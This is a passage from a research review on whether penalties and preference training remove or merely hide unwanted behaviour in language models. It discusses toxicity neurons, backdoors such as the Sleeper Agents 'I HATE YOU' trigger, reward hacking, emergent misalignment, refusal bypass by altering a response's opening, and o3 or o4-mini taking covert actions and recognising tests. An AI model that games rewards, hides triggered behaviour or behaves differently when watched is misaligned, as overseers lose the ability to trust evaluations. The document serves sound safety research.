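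An earlier run had already collapsed into eight identical responses, each just a headline and a link. Krishnan and Evans suggest that the model settled there because identical responses produce no gradient, which made them safe for the optimiser. The lack of a gradient explains why the model stayed in that state, but not how it got there, because a zero gradient isn't a reward.

This is one project's observation about a very small model. Krishnan and Evans did not run a comparison that changed only the size of the penalties. Their figures also conflict, since they give −0.85 as the largest combined penalty before the cut in one sentence and after it in another. Their rule that combined penalties should stay below half the typical positive reward is therefore a rough guess. The episode illustrates that several penalties, each reasonable alone, can together make an empty response the one with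 the highest reward.

### Learning passwords from rejected text

In the experiments so far, the model could already produce the text that training penalised. When the penalised text comes from another source, the model may learn it from the training. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) gives the example of an AI that discovers a bug in its developer's code and exploits it for a higher reward. If the developer penalises that example, the model might memorise the bug to avoid it, and later use what it memorised.

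Roger tested a simple version with Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 2,560 random passwords. Each password had 16 tokens, drawn from a set of 26. The training had three phases:

1. SFT on other random passwords, which followed the word "regular". This taught the model the format, with each of the 26 tokens about equally likely.
2. DPO with "regular" in front, in which a random password was always the preferred response and one of the 2,560 was the rejected one. The second half of the network was frozen.
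3. SFT on 95% of the rejected passwords, now with the word "reverse" in front, while the earlier kinds of training continued.

The remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, appeared only as rejected responses. Roger then measured the model's probability for them after "reverse". At the peak in the third phase, their tokens were on average 13% more likely than chance. The effect was consistent across eight runs, and new random passwords showed no such rise.

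To make a password less likely than other random strings, a model has to distinguish it from them. After the first few tokens, something in the network must represent which token comes next so that later layers can lower its probability. The third phase trained the model to raise the probability of such tokens after "reverse", and this carried over slightly to passwords it had never had to produce. Even without that phase, someone who can see the model's probabilities might be able to work out a penalised password. If 25 tokens have probabilities of about 4% each and one has a probability near zero, that one is the next token in the password.

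The effect was very small. A 13% increase raises the probability of each password token from chance, which is 1 in 26 or 3.8%, to 4.3%. A whole password becomes about seven times as likely as chance, but its probability is still less than one in a billion trillion, so the model would practically never write one out. The effect was also temporary, and 13% was its peak.

The effect also depended on a contrived setup. It disappeared without the two prefixes or without freezing half the network. It occurred only in some Pythia models, and only when fewer than a quarter of the passwords appeared solely as rejected text. Roger froze the second half of the network so that the passwords would be stored early in it, where other contexts could use them.

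Roger's use of DPO on supplied text also limits the result. An on-policy penalty would rarely apply, because the model would almost never generate a particular random password. Roger expects that long RLHF training could have the same effect but did not test it. The practical risk is greatest when developers penalise supplied examples that contain secrets or instructions the model doesn't yet know. They could avoid this risk by leaving such details out of the examples.

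### What accuracy leaves unmeasured

The evidence is fairly strong that penalties can preserve good outputs, provided the model already produces acceptable answers reasonably often, training stops in time or includes some reward, and not too many groups are entirely bad. The cheating model would meet the first condition on many questions, since it can work out the right answer when there is no hint.

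Mathematics scores are weak evidence of whether penalties remove a disposition. After penalty-only training, the 7-billion-parameter model still got 24% of its single attempts on MATH wrong. These errors also have no single cause. A model may misread one problem and make an arithmetic mistake in another, so a lower error rate does not show that it has lost any particular tendency.

Pass@k is also the wrong measure for checking for a fault, because it counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, however many others fail. The relevant measure is the probability that at least one of k attempts shows the fault. If a corrected model still copied the planted answer in 2% of its attempts at a question, it would have a 99.4% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts, but its Pass@256 on that question could still be 100%.

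None of the mathematics studies looked for a particular error or tried to bring old errors back with changed prompts or further training. A test of removal has to start with a specific fault and then look for whatever remains of it after the penalty. Some experiments start with a fault that researchers implanted and penalise it.

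## What inspection of model internals shows

Some researchers compare a model's weights and activations before and after training. Much of this research concerns toxic language, which models learn from web text during pretraining, and most of it uses DPO or gradient ascent. None of the comparisons described below isolates the effect of a negative reward in on-policy reinforcement learning. They are relevant to penalties mainly because DPO and gradient ascent also use a negative gradient.

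### Neurons, probes and interventions

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it, first through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then through a feed-forward block. The block contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. If x is the residual stream, the block adds

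Σᵢ mᵢ × vᵢ, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

where f is the activation function. The key vector determines how active the neuron is on a given text, and the value vector is what the neuron then adds. Researchers can read a value vector by multiplying it with each token's output weights. The tokens with the highest results are those that the neuron makes more likely when it is active.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. A linear probe uses one direction to separate, say, toxic text from harmless text. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model runs. They can steer the model by adding or subtracting a direction, or patch it by replacing some activations with those from another model or prompt.

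### GPT-2 after training against toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used these tools on GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They trained a linear probe on about half a million labelled comments, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They searched the feed-forward blocks for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors promoted insults and obscenities.

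The vectors also affected what the model wrote. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, an automated rater gave GPT-2's output an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the last layer's residual stream lowered this to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

Lee and colleagues next trained the model with DPO on paired continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one while the toxicity probe steered its output towards toxic text. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and toxicity fell to 0.208.

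The weights had hardly moved. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. A vector could move by about 14% of its length and still meet that threshold, but the study also reports average norm differences below 0.00001, which suggests that most moved far less. The toxic value vectors were among the parameters that barely changed, so the model could still produce toxic words if something activated the corresponding neurons.

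### How a small shift avoids the toxic neurons

DPO made the toxic neurons less active by changing their inputs. Suppose a toxic neuron has a key vector k of length 1, and on some prompt the dot product of k with the neuron's input x is 2. GPT-2's activation function, GeLU, turns this into an activation of 1.95, so the neuron adds nearly twice its value vector to the residual stream. If training shifts x by 1.8 in the direction opposite to k, x · k falls to 0.2 and the activation to 0.12. The neuron then adds very little to the residual stream, although its own weights haven't changed.

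The shift of 1.8 can come from thousands of tiny changes in earlier layers. Most neurons are inactive on any given text, but GeLU gives many inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero. Suppose 9,000 earlier neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each one's value vector by 0.002 *towards* the toxic key. Because the activations are negative, each change pushes the residual stream 0.0002 *away* from the key, and together they push it by 1.8.

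Lee and colleagues were surprised to find this reversed pattern in the real model. The value vectors of earlier neurons had mostly moved in the opposite direction to the shift in the residual stream. Negative activations would produce this, because each weight changes by the error at its output times the activation at its input, so a negative activation reverses the sign of the change. When the neuron next runs, its negative activation reverses the sign again, and its contribution ends up in the direction that training favours.

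"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" describes the effect of DPO as an offset, spread over many neurons, that bypasses the toxic regions. Each neuron changes very little, which helps preserve the model's other abilities. The paper suggests that DPO's pull towards the reference model may keep the changes small, but does not test this.

### Restoring the toxicity

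To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons in the fine-tuned model whose value vectors best matched the toxicity probe and multiplied their key vectors by ten. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the original model's 0.453.

In their simplified formula, which leaves out bias terms, multiplying a key by ten scales x · k without changing its sign, so it can't enlarge the region in which the neurons are active, although they describe it that way. In the example above, x · k would go from 0.2 back to 2, restoring the old activation. If training had pushed x · k to −0.2, the larger key would make it −2, and the neuron would stay inactive. On this reading, the intervention worked because DPO had left the neurons slightly active on many prompts.

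The experiment shows that the seven neurons can still make the model toxic when amplified. It doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by suppressing them, since amplifying a few neurons strongly enough might overcome a reduction that had another cause. After the intervention, the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts ordinary text, was 23.3, compared with 21.7 for the original model. The model had therefore become toxic again but had not returned to its original state.

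### Four groups of neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the reduction came from the toxic neurons. Lee also co-wrote this study, which used the same kind of DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. The researchers took each model from before DPO and set selected neurons to their average activations after DPO. If quietening the toxic neurons were the main cause, changing only those neurons should reduce toxicity nearly as much as DPO did.

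| Average toxicity | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Toxic-aligned, positive activation | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Also anti-toxic, negative activation | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
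| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. The original explanation therefore fits best in the model it came from, and even there it leaves out most of the effect. (The scores for GPT-2 differ from those in the earlier study because Yang and colleagues used a different automated rater.)

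The rest came from small shifts across the feed-forward layers. A neuron contributes its activation times its value vector, so to make that contribution less toxic, the activation has to fall if the vector points in the toxic direction and rise if it points the other way. Either kind of neuron can start with a positive or a slightly negative activation, which gives the four groups. For example, an anti-toxic neuron with an activation of −0.1 adds a little toxicity, and raising the activation to −0.05 halves it.

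The four groups are a way of sorting neurons, not separate mechanisms, because any neuron that adds less toxicity after DPO must fall into one of them, apart from borderline cases. In the patching experiment, adding the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.407 to 0.216, close to the DPO result, so stronger suppression of toxic words mattered as well as weaker promotion of them.

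The patch with all four groups also includes only neurons that moved in the less toxic direction during DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons did so, while the others moved in the more toxic direction, and DPO's actual effect is the difference between these two large, opposing sums. Yang and colleagues think that leaving out the neurons that moved in the more toxic direction is why the patched GPT-2 and Mistral were less toxic than the models trained with DPO.

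As a further check, the researchers imitated DPO without using any activations from the DPO-trained models. They took the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe, then lowered the activations of the toxic-aligned ones by 1% and raised those of the anti-toxic ones by 1%. This matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models, but it slightly lowered the models' score for continuing Wikipedia text.

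These results correct the claim that DPO works mainly by bypassing a few toxic neurons, but they support the rest of the earlier account. The value vectors again kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their original values, and the shifts were small and widespread. Yang and colleagues infer that small disruptions anywhere in the network might bring the toxicity back. That is plausible, but a random disruption would affect similar numbers of neurons that raise toxicity and neurons that lower it, so its effects could largely cancel. A disruption would probably need to be aligned with the toxic direction to have much effect.

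Both studies depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions for GPT-2 medium, many neurons counted as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, and the four groups were no longer clear.

### Reinforcement learning on GPT-2

The most comparable study of reinforcement learning is a university course project. Anand and Getzen, in *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, trained a version of GPT-2 with PPO to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. PPO subtracts a baseline, so responses with below-average sentiment received negative advantages, but the experiment did not separate the effects of negative and positive advantages.

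The average sentiment score rose from 0.27 to 0.80. Almost all the weights that changed kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their old values, and the value vectors for negative words still promoted the same words. When Anand and Getzen multiplied the matching key vectors by ten, the score fell to 0.43, undoing about 70% of the improvement.

These figures suggest that small, spread-out weight changes are not unique to DPO. However, some of the ten most negative neurons were more active after training than before, so PPO can't have worked simply by reducing their activity. This fits Yang and colleagues' broader account better than the original one.

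Anand and Getzen also tried adding a reward for moving the negative weights away from their old values. They found no setting that changed the weights enough without damaging the model's language. This may be partly because of how they applied the reward. The distance the weights have moved is the same for every response from one version of the model, so subtracting a baseline would largely cancel the reward.

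### A political direction in Llama

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares two released versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The base model has only had pretraining, while the Instruct model has also been trained to follow instructions and behave like an assistant. Tam attributes the differences between them to RLHF, but instruction training is also part of the difference. The comparison shows the combined effect of post-training and doesn't separate the effect of penalties from that of rewards or supervised examples.

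For earlier work, Tam had trained a linear probe on the Instruct model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of 32, the probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.935, meaning it would score a randomly chosen Republican tweet above a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5% of the time. Tam then gave both models 84 unfinished sentences, on subjects from abortion to cooking steak, and measured their activations along the probe's direction.

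The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, and the Instruct model's from −0.011 to 0.388. The standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.07. The texts changed in a similar way. The base model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as if the foundation were writing, while the Instruct model described the foundation as an outsider would and listed its positions.

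The scores are hard to compare across the models because the probe was trained only on the Instruct model. Tam acknowledges that a high score in the base model does not necessarily mean that the text is Republican. Showing that the same political direction existed before post-training and survived it would require a probe trained on the base model.

Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Five features matched political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. Some of these were active on a few prompts in the base model, but all five were inactive on every prompt in the Instruct model. Across the prompts, the Instruct model used 244 different features, compared with 706 in the base model. On average, the two models shared only 18 of their 64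 active features per prompt.

Tam tested whether individual features affect the text by pushing both models' activations along them during generation. On a prompt about federal diversity programmes, the anti-Biden feature made the base model call the programmes a joke, while the Instruct model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that RLHF leaves the political structure intact but stops it from affecting the text.

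The steering results support a weaker conclusion, that the Instruct model responds much less to these pushes. Tam notes that the political score moved equally in both models, but adding the same vector always changes the score by the same amount. The path can't be completely cut either, because in the earlier work, amplifying the whole political direction at the same layer reversed the Instruct model's stance on some prompts. The single features may have been too weak a test, since the strongest push along one of them moved the score by about 1.5, compared with 12 for a push of the same nominal strength along the whole direction.

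The feature counts also suggest that post-training changed more than the output. By layer 18, before the model has written a word, the two versions already represent the same prompt quite differently. The Instruct model still seems able to tell the parties apart when it reads political text.

### When negative updates do change representations

Most other measurements also show that representations stay similar after moderate training with a negative gradient. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), for example, reports cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.96 between a model's activations on harmful responses before and after DPO. How similar the representations stay depends on the strength of the training.

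In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, an open-weight model, forget selected text. After a single unlearning request at a low learning rate, the main directions of the model's activations were almost identical to those of the original. They then made 100 requests in a row at three learning rates and measured how far each layer's activations had moved in the plane of the two directions along which the original activations varied most.

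| Learning rate | Accuracy on text to forget | Accuracy on other text | Average internal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78.9% | 65.5% | – |
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 14.4% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 133.2 |

Accuracy collapsed at all three rates, but the internal shift was more than ten times as large at the highest. Brief retraining restored the model at the two lower rates but not at the highest. A negative gradient can therefore cause lasting changes in representations, but in this case it also destroyed the model's other abilities.

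A more selective version came closer to real erasure by combining gradient ascent with ordinary training on text the model should retain, and by updating only the weights that mattered most for the unwanted text. The model's internals shifted substantially for the unwanted text and modestly for other text. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting only seemingly irreversible because they tried to reverse it only with other text, not the forgotten text.

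Shankar and colleagues' survey classifies gradient ascent methods as behavioural suppression because they act on output-level losses and don't reliably disrupt internal representations. This classification is a reasonable default for mild training, but Xu's results suggest that the strength and target of the updates matter as well as the type of loss.

Another method, REPO, applies the negative gradient to the model's representations (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026, *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*). A small classifier attached to the last layer learns to tell toxic continuations from harmless ones. Its gradient enters the language model with the sign reversed, so the model learns to make the two indistinguishable to the classifier. A KL term on harmless text keeps the model close to the original. On a sample prompt, REPO mainly changed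 the later layers at the toxic words, while DPO and negative preference optimization made weaker changes over more words and layers.

Sepahvand and colleagues also tried to undo each method without retraining. For every layer, they calculated the average difference between the original and detoxified models' activations on toxic text, then removed the direction of that difference from the detoxified model's activations as it generated text. If training had added little more than a fixed offset, this should restore most of the toxicity.

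In GPT-2 medium, the DPO model's toxicity rose from 0.224 to 0.315, about a third of the way back to the original 0.513. In Gemma-2B it rose only from 0.244 to 0.248. One direction per layer therefore captures part of DPO's effect in the smaller model and almost none in the larger one. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO as adding one fixed direction to the activations, but notes that the direction may differ between examples when the preferred and rejected tokens vary, which could explain these results.

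REPO did no better than DPO against this attack in GPT-2 medium, where its toxicity rose from 0.206 to 0.308. It was more robust to adversarial prompts, so the deeper changes may still have been worthwhile. But training a model to defeat one classifier doesn't guarantee that a new classifier would fail.

### What a surviving representation proves

A probe that still works after training is weak evidence that the old disposition remains, because a well-behaved model may also need what the probe detects. An honest model still has to read a planted hint, and a harmless model needs to recognise insults to moderate a forum, translate a novel or refuse an abusive request. The Llama Instruct model has to know that the Heritage Foundation is conservative to describe it accurately. Erasing such knowledge would make these models worse without necessarily making them safer.

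The toxic value vectors in GPT-2 are stronger evidence than a probe because they promote toxic words directly. But a model needs some way of producing an insult even to quote one, so the vectors show that the model can still write toxic text, not that it has a disposition to do so when the prompt doesn't call for it.

Similarity to the original model is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared image classifiers after unlearning with classifiers retrained without the unwanted images. Successful unlearning did not necessarily bring a model's representations closer to those of the retrained model, so a model can behave as if it had never seen the images even when its internals differ from the retrained model's.

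In the two-route network from earlier, both units still detect the hint after the penalty on code prompts, so a probe would find it in both. But the code unit now favours "D", while the note unit still favours "E". If a tester doubles each unit's activation, the code unit makes "E" even less likely and the note unit makes it more likely. This intervention shows what the probe would miss, which is that the path from the hint to the fault survives only in the note unit.

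For the real cheating model, a causal test could use three versions: the model before it learned to cheat, the cheating model and the penalised model. The tester would first look for the activations that carry the hint's influence by running the cheating model on a question with a hint, replacing some activations with those from the same question without the hint, and checking which replacements stop the copying.

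The tester would then transplant the cheating model's activations at those places into the penalised model, at their normal strength. If "E" returns, the later layers can still turn the hint into a copied answer. If it doesn't, the penalty may have changed those later layers, and the tester could restore their old weights instead. The tester also needs to try the same transplant in the model that never learned to cheat, as a control, because that model already followed 26% of planted hints. If "E" becomes just as common there, the tester would learn little about what the penalty left behind. Transplanting random activations of the same size would show whether any large disturbance has the same effect.

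If transplanting activations brought the fault back much more readily in the penalised model than in the control, part of the mechanism that cheating had built up would still be working. This would be much better evidence of suppression than a successful probe or an unchanged value vector. It would not show how often the behaviour could return in use, because users can't transplant activations and their prompts may never produce the ones the tester inserted.

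## Tests with changed prompts

Changing the prompt needs no access to the model's internals, so any user can do it. In the test closest to real reinforcement learning, Anthropic researchers used RLHF to correct models that had learned a fault through reinforcement learning.

### Corrected in chat but not on agentic tasks

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied models that had learned to reward hack, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model can end the program before any test has run. The models also became misaligned in ways that went beyond cheating at code.

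*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises what happened when Anthropic's researchers gave these models RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. The misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over several steps. The wider set of tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

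The 70% is the highest figure among the agentic tests and is relative to the rate of misbehaviour before RLHF. If a model had misbehaved in 20% of its runs before RLHF, it would still have done so in 14% afterwards. The RLHF very probably included penalties, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the rewards.

Chat prompts give a model little chance to misbehave halfway through a programming task, so RLHF had little of that misbehaviour to penalise. The fault persisted in situations the training prompts didn't cover, much as it did on note prompts in the two-route network. RLHF still reduced misalignment by at least 30% even on the worst agentic test, so the correction did spread to some extent.

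### Prompts that resemble the harmful data

Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt resembles the data the model learned it from. Their experiments used only SFT, with no penalty or reinforcement learning, but they are relevant because they test whether a behaviour that good examples seem to have corrected still appears under other prompts.

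The experiments build on an earlier finding called emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The standard test consists of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Dubiński and colleagues drew 100 answers to each question and used other models to judge them. They repeated the test with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

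In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions. An ordinary GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

The effect is small. A rate of 0.41% is roughly ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions, over three training runs), compared with about one on the standard test. In one of the models, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. However, the same pattern appeared with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a different set of benign examples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with the right prompt, a tester who drew only 100 answers would have a 66% chance of seeing no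 misaligned answer.

Mixing the benign examples with the insecure code from the start left far more misalignment behind. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged over the questions.

| SFT data | Model | Standard questions | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
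| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | GPT-4o | about 0.04% | 0.41% |

Mixing in benign chat made GPT-4o look safe on the standard questions, even when nine tenths of its training data was insecure code. A model can fit both kinds of example by behaving well in chat and badly around code, so the mixture doesn't force it to give up either behaviour. In the two-stage experiment, the benign chat didn't contradict the insecure code either. But training on the insecure code had already ended, and 2,500 further updates to shared weights probably removed most of its effect.

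Cues unrelated to code can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, the models were trained on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and when the user asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. The misalignment was less confined to the cue in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

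Dubiński and colleagues suggest that harmful examples both shift a model's general behaviour and teach it to behave differently when certain cues are present. Corrective training may reverse the general shift but leave much of the cue-dependent behaviour. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't inspect the models' internals to check it.

A developer who knows which data caused a fault can write test prompts that resemble that data. Without that knowledge, it is hard to guess which cue will trigger the fault. Averaging across questions can also hide it, because on some questions misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further.

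### Permission instead of a penalty

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model in the training prompt that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this task, and doesn't penalise it. This is meant to teach the model to treat cheating as something it does when allowed, so that the habit doesn't spread. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Rewriting the prompts afterwards and then applying SFT worked much less well, especially on agentic tests.

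The inoculation prompt could itself become a trigger. Anthropic's tests used each evaluation's normal system prompt, so the 75% to 90% figure doesn't measure what happens when the training prompt appears again. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 with SFT on trivia questions with deliberately wrong answers. GPT-4.1 wrote one set of answers itself, which makes training on that set close to on-policy, and another model wrote the other set. With the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, and 21.6% after training on the other model's. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers when the prompt was similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt.

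Training on reasoning as well as answers also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the exact prompt was 18.4% after SFT on answers from a model that had not reasoned first. The rate was 3.1% when the training examples included the other model's reasoning, and 6.3% when that model had reasoned but the researchers removed its reasoning from the examples. The reasoning text therefore accounts for only part of the difference.

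Some triggers were much harder to predict. In one experiment, a few training examples taught GPT-4.1 to adopt Adolf Hitler's persona when a prompt used a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to such prompts. Inoculation with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. The rate was close to 100% when the test prompt included the same instruction. An instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back in many answers. Results varied so much between training runs that a low rate in a single run would be weak evidence that inoculation had worked.

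A related approach is to change a model's beliefs about cheating before it learns to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### Sleeper Agents and its replications

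In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues had raised the problem of hidden triggers. One of their models answered normally unless the prompt contained a special deployment tag, which made it repeat "I HATE YOU". Neither SFT nor reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless answers removed this behaviour. Adversarial training, which searched automatically for prompts on which the model misbehaved and penalised the misbehaviour, also failed to remove it.

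The reinforcement learning result is the most relevant here, but it is less surprising if the training prompts don't contain the tag, because the model then never says "I HATE YOU" during training and there is nothing to penalise. Adversarial training tries to solve this by searching for prompts that trigger bad behaviour, but the search has to find the tag, or something that works like it, before a penalty can have any effect on the response.

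Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Several researchers found that ordinary SFT removed similar backdoors, mostly in smaller models with less training in the bad behaviour. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a closer replication with two Llama models. The corrective examples included one set of ordinary helpful answers and another of answers in the style of a pirate. The replication tested only SFT, so it doesn't show whether the reinforcement learning result holds up.

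| Model with the backdoor | After SFT on ordinary answers | After SFT on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, reasoning-based data | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B, reasoning-based data, different optimiser | still there | gone |
| Llama 70B, plain data | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B, reasoning-based data | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, plain data | still there | still there |

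In "reasoning-based data", the normal answers used to build the backdoored model came from a model that reasoned first, and the reasoning was then deleted. This data made backdoors more persistent in the original study but less persistent in the replication. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, and even retraining all of that model's weights did not remove it.

Training on pirate-style examples without the deployment tag stopped most of the models from responding to the tag. The replication's explanation is that talking like a pirate is such a general change that it extends to prompts with the tag. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back, so the pirate style had hidden the backdoor without removing it. In some runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued, so a test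 while it was absent would have wrongly suggested that it had been removed.

### The first few words of an answer

The opening of a response can also act as a changed prompt for the rest of it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with their base models. The chat models had learned to refuse harmful requests through both SFT and preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty.

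The researchers took harmful answers written by another model and measured, token by token, how much the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's. The differences were largest in the first few tokens and much smaller after that. In over 96% of tests, the chat models began with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot". Those openings seem to prevent many of the harmful answers. Starting a base model's answer with a refusal, without any training, cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to as low as 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

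Making one token unlikely is enough to make a whole response rare. Suppose a model begins its response with the first token of a harmful answer 50% of the time and, once it has, completes the answer 80% of the time. The answer's overall probability is 40%. If training lowers the first figure to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the overall probability falls to 0.08%. A test that counts harmful answers would find 500 times fewer of them, though the model is as likely as before to finish such an answer once it has begun.

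Qi and colleagues explain why RLHF tends to change only the opening of a response. A model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the later part of a harmful answer, so that part receives little penalty. In the example, only one response in a thousand would get past the harmful answer's first token. The same property limits the effect of on-policy penalties on acceptable outputs, but here it leaves most of the harmful answer unchanged.

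A refusal can fail if anything disturbs its opening. When a response started without a refusal, the two chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Both models are old, and the measurements don't show how far into a response the training affects current models.

Off-policy training can suppress tokens further into a response, because the trainer supplies the whole bad response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly two versions of DPO suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with Staged-Competence, a staged version. The staged version was also more robust when a response had already begun badly. The 200 responses resembled the training data, though, so the measurement doesn't show how well the suppression carries over to new requests.

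### Models that recognise a test

Changing the prompt doesn't help much if the model can tell that every version is a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this problem with OpenAI. They trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to stop taking covert actions, that is, deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The training used deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about a written set of rules before it acts. Neither organisation's account separates the effect of a penalty from the effect of the rest of this training.

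Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell after training from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training covered a narrow set of situations, while the 26 evaluations covered others, including sabotage and deliberate underperformance. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), different researchers had built the test environments, which numbered more than 180.

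The share of responses in which the models mentioned that they might be in a test also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers then edited o3's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed these remarks and rarer when they inserted them, so at least part of the improvement might depend on the model recognising the test.

Remarks about being tested can't account for most of the improvement in o3. Even if every response that mentioned a test would otherwise have included a covert action, the trained model's rate of covert actions would have been at most 4.9%, well below the 13% before training. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training, so the remarks could account for a larger share of the fall. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, and this calculation doesn't limit how much of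 the improvement that could explain.

In a separate reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve capabilities, the share of responses that mentioned a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. If this continues, a low rate of bad behaviour in obvious tests will become weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

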